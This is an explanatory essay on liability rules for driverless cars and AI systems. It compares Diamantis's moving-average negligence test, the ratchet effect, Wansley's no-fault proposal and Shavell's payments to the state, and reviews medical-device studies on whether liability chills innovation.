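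Marchant and Lindor explain why manufacturers might be nervous about driverless cars. In a federal study of 5,471 crashes, the driver was the primary cause in 5,096 and the vehicle in only 130. Without a driver, the maker is the obvious target after a crash. If driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes but their makers had to answer for all of them, the makers would face about eight times as many cases as they do now. Much of the added cost would be a transfer from owners, who would need less insurance and could pay more for the car. It could still frighten a company that has never had to insure against driving mistakes.

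Paying for every injury crash need not be expensive for a very safe fleet. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the company paid an average of $200,000 for each, it would owe about 13 cents a mile, or 67 cents on a five-mile ride, which fares could probably cover. Waymo has driven more than 271 million miles under existing American law, and it was a regulator that took away Cruise's permits after the dragging. The case for leniency is stronger for a system that is only slightly safer than people, since it would have more crashes to pay for, but delaying that system would also cause fewer deaths than delaying a much safer one.

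Another way to protect a young technology is to delay the stricter rule. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out a national scheme of manufacturer responsibility that would begin when a quarter of registered vehicles are highly automated. Companies could plan for the change, but the threshold has no obvious connection to how safe the cars would be by then.

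### Diamantis's moving average

Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that human performance is too low a standard for many tasks, and that there are often too few other AI systems to set one. He would therefore count an AI system as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the average across all the people and AI systems doing the same task.

Suppose human drivers cause 4 crashes per million miles, fleet A causes 1 and fleet B causes 3. At first, people do 90% of the driving and each fleet does 5%. The bar is the average weighted by miles:

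0.90 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.8

Both fleets pass. Some years later people do only 20% of the driving and each fleet does 40%:

0.20 × 4 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 = 2.4

Fleet B now fails, although its cars drive as they did before and are still safer than people. With two fleets of equal size, B fails as soon as people drive less than half the miles. The main attraction of the test is that a company can predict this and has time to improve. The test is lenient when the alternative is mostly human drivers and stricter when something better is widely available.

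The fleet with the lowest crash rate, here Fleet A, can never be worse than average, so it never pays damages. It could ignore a cheap fix that would halve its crashes, because making the fix would save it no damages. If it took over all the driving, its own record would become the standard, and its crash rate could rise every year without it failing the test.

Under this test, liability also stops abruptly at a threshold. B's own crashes count towards the average, so the threshold falls as B improves, and B has to get down to 2 crashes per million miles to pass. It would pay for every injury it caused at 2.1 but for none at 2. B therefore has a strong reason to reach 2, but no reason to improve further until people drive less or fleet A improves.

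Diamantis says the rule would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those, but this is not quite true for B. If damages forced B off the road, the overall rate would rise from 2.4 to 2.8 if people drove its miles instead, but fall to 1.6 if fleet A did. The rule doesn't take into account which of these would happen, so it works as intended only if something better replaces a system that is worse than average.

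Victims may find the test hardest to accept. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asks whether a company would owe nothing if its car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided its fleet beat the baseline. Diamantis says yes. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light would therefore get no compensation from the company if its fleet beat the baseline. He could argue that better incentives justify this result, but strict liability would compensate the cyclist and also give fleet A a reason to improve.

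Comparing rates also requires a count of how often people and machines do the same thing. For driving, that count can be miles driven. It is much harder to count how much bad advice friends, websites and financial advisers give per thousand conversations, so the test would be difficult to apply to a chatbot.

### The ratchet effect

Abbott and Diamantis both want the standard to rise as machines improve, which risks a ratchet effect. In the classic example, Soviet factory managers who beat one year's production target got a higher one the next year, so sensible managers learned to produce a little less than they could.

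The same thing can happen to a safety team. Suppose the company that built design 2 could discover a change that costs 5 a year and prevents 10 of harm. The change would cut the cost to society from 60 to 55. But if the law requires cost-justified care, the discovery would raise the company's own cost from 20 to 25, because a court that knew about the change would expect the company to make it. If nobody looks for the change, the company goes on paying 20. Under strict liability, the change would cut the company's cost from 60 to 55, so the company would have a reason to look for it.

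This is a serious weakness in the capability standard, and the table of three designs doesn't show it because the table assumes that every option is already known. In the omitted-sensor problem, a company also lowers its duty by having less to work with. Shavell includes research among the decisions that strict liability would improve, because a company that pays for all the harm benefits from any way of reducing it, even one that no court has heard of.

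Courts can weaken the ratchet without giving up the standard, for example by basing each company's duty mainly on what its rivals achieve. In Diamantis's test, if fleet A halved its crash rate while doing 40% of the driving, the crash-rate limit would fall from 2.4 to 2.2. Fleet A would still pass easily, but fleet B would have to improve more to meet the limit. A company might even improve its cars partly to make the standard harder for a competitor to meet. But the companies might all delay improvements together, as the tug owners did with radios.

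Another way is to restrict what counts as evidence. American federal courts generally don't let an injured person use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was defective, although they can allow it as evidence that a better design was feasible if the company disputes that. The European Union's new directive stops courts from finding a product defective merely because a better one has come out. These rules protect a company that fixes a known problem, but they do less for one deciding whether to look for problems, since its internal test results may still be used against it in court.

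### Paying regardless of fault

Most crashes involving robotaxis start with someone else's mistake. In *The End of Accidents*, Wansley (2021) argues that advanced automated vehicles rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid ones they could have prevented. Companies have little reason to prevent these crashes if they aren't held responsible when the other driver was negligent. He would make a company responsible for every crash in which its vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of who was at fault.

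In the insurers' review of 64 Waymo crashes, the reviewers thought the Waymo might have been the main contributor in ten. Suppose the other 54 crashes cost $50,000 each, and that a $500,000 change to how the cars slow down would prevent a third of them. The change would save $900,000, so it is clearly worth making. A company that pays only when it is at fault would save nothing by making it, but under Wansley's rule the company would come out $400,000 ahead.

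The capability standard could in theory lead to the same result, if a court found that the car should have avoided the other driver's mistake. But somebody would have to prove this in 54 separate cases, and many of the claimants would be the drivers who made the mistakes. Wansley's rule doesn't require anyone to reconstruct the crashes. The company already has the logs and the engineers, so it can work out itself which crashes are worth preventing.

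It seems unfair to make a company pay when someone runs into the back of its stationary car, and doing so might slow the arrival of safer cars. Human drivers pay for perhaps half of the crashes they are in, because the other driver is to blame for the rest. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would pay for about 1.9. Waymo could pay for all 0.67 of its own and its bill would still be only about a third of theirs. But a fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would pay about 60% more than human drivers do, although it is safer. A fleet that had to pay for every crash would be at a disadvantage until it halved the human crash rate.

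The remaining difficulty is that if the robotaxi company pays whenever someone tailgates one of its cars and hits it, other drivers have less reason to keep their distance. Traffic police and the fear of injury would still deter tailgating, but Talley's analysis suggests that dropping the victim's-fault defence altogether goes too far.

Shavell's redesign of liability keeps both sides careful by sending damages somewhere other than to the other side. He considers a future in which every car drives itself. Two cars collide, and the passenger in each loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each side pays the other $25,000. The payments cancel out, leaving each side $25,000 worse off, the same as if there were no liability. Each side therefore still takes account of only half the cost of the crash.

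Shavell would have each side pay its $25,000 to the state. Neither side receives compensation, so each also bears its own loss and faces the full $50,000. If the manufacturers pay, they would pass the cost on as a fee per mile. With one such crash per million miles, the fee would be 2.5 cents, and passengers would face another 2.5 cents a mile in expected losses of their own. Passengers would then choose safer cars and skip journeys that weren't worth the risk, which a negligence rule would not make them do.

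This result relies on passengers knowing how safe each car is. In the model, ordinary strict liability makes no difference only because passengers who bear their own losses already demand safe cars. If passengers can't judge how safe the software is, making its manufacturer pay for their losses should improve it.

The obvious objection is that injured people get nothing. Shavell replies that they can insure themselves, and that ordinary insurance compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do. That is reasonable for passengers with good health insurance, but much less so for those without it. He also concedes that both sides would want to hide a crash, since reporting it would cost them a combined $50,000, but he expects electronic records to prevent this. It would be unwise to rely on records that only the company controls, given that Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left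 out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Shavell's rule improves incentives much less when the victim is a pedestrian. A robotaxi company loses almost nothing when its car hits a child, so ordinary strict liability already makes it pay for nearly all the harm. Shavell accepts that the gain from his rule may be modest where one side does the harm and the other suffers it. In Santa Monica, the rule would have taken away the girl's compensation and, applied literally, charged her family for any damage to the car, while barely changing Waymo's incentives.

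For harm to people outside the car, the best of these rules is probably ordinary strict liability, with damages reduced when the victim was seriously careless. It gives companies a reason to prevent harm in ways no court would think of, avoids most of the ratchet and doesn't require a jury to imagine a better machine. If adoption turns out to be too slow, a subsidy can address that.

Strict liability has a drawback that the numbers don't measure. A commentary in Lawfare argues that it avoids scrutiny of the people and processes behind an AI system, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. A company that treats crashes as a running cost may never have to explain why it chose 17 mph. But regulators can still ask for an explanation, and negligence cases often settle without one.

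The rule also works poorly outside physical accidents. A company can raise its fares to cover the crashes its cars cause, but the owner of a free chatbot that gives good medical advice to thousands of people collects nothing from them. If the owner had to pay for every harmful answer, it might stop the chatbot from discussing medicine at all. A duty to take cost-justified care is easier to defend in such cases, because a court can consider the useful answers as well as the harmful ones.

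### What companies have done when liability changed

Developers often warn that liability stifles innovation. The best evidence comes from medical devices, and it is mixed.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell in American states that passed laws limiting what doctors and hospitals can owe injured patients. If liability stifled innovation, patenting should have risen. It fell by about 14%, according to *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016), and the effect was largest in fields where patients sue most often. This is probably because doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make mistakes less likely, and they want them less once the law protects them. The laws didn't seem to affect the number of highest-quality inventions.

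Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reports that innovation in implants fell a great deal after the risk of lawsuits rose sharply for the companies supplying the polymers used in them. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. A company that sells a few dollars' worth of plastic for an implant has little to gain from the sale and a lot to lose in court, so it may prefer to stop selling. A developer that charges a few cents for access to a general-purpose model could refuse to sell to a hospital or a small medical company for the same reason.

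A third study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, when 16 of them faced a total of 37 mass lawsuits. During a lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendant introduced new products of the type at issue about 40% less often than before, a loss of nearly three years' worth of new products. Competitors making the same type of device also slowed down, but by less.

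The slowdown ended soon after the litigation did, and it didn't spread to the firms' other products or reduce their patenting. Devices introduced after a lawsuit also had fewer and less serious reported problems than earlier ones. Patients may have been better off without some of the missing products, so the 40% isn't entirely a loss. Still, anyone waiting for a good device during those seven years bore some of the burden of making later devices safer.

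These studies suggest that liability can both push companies towards safer products and drive useful suppliers out of a market. They don't settle whether the human baseline or the capability standard is better, because they measure the effect of more or less liability while what failures are judged against stays much the same. Medical devices also go through safety regulation that most AI systems do not.

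For AI, the evidence so far is mostly theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells other companies access to its AI model so they can build products with it. Making the provider liable for accidents gives it a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also reduces the profits of everyone involved, which leaves less to spend. Either effect can be larger, depending on what the paper assumes about accident costs. In one version the effects cancel out, so safety spending and profits stay the same and the provider raises its fees to cover the damages.
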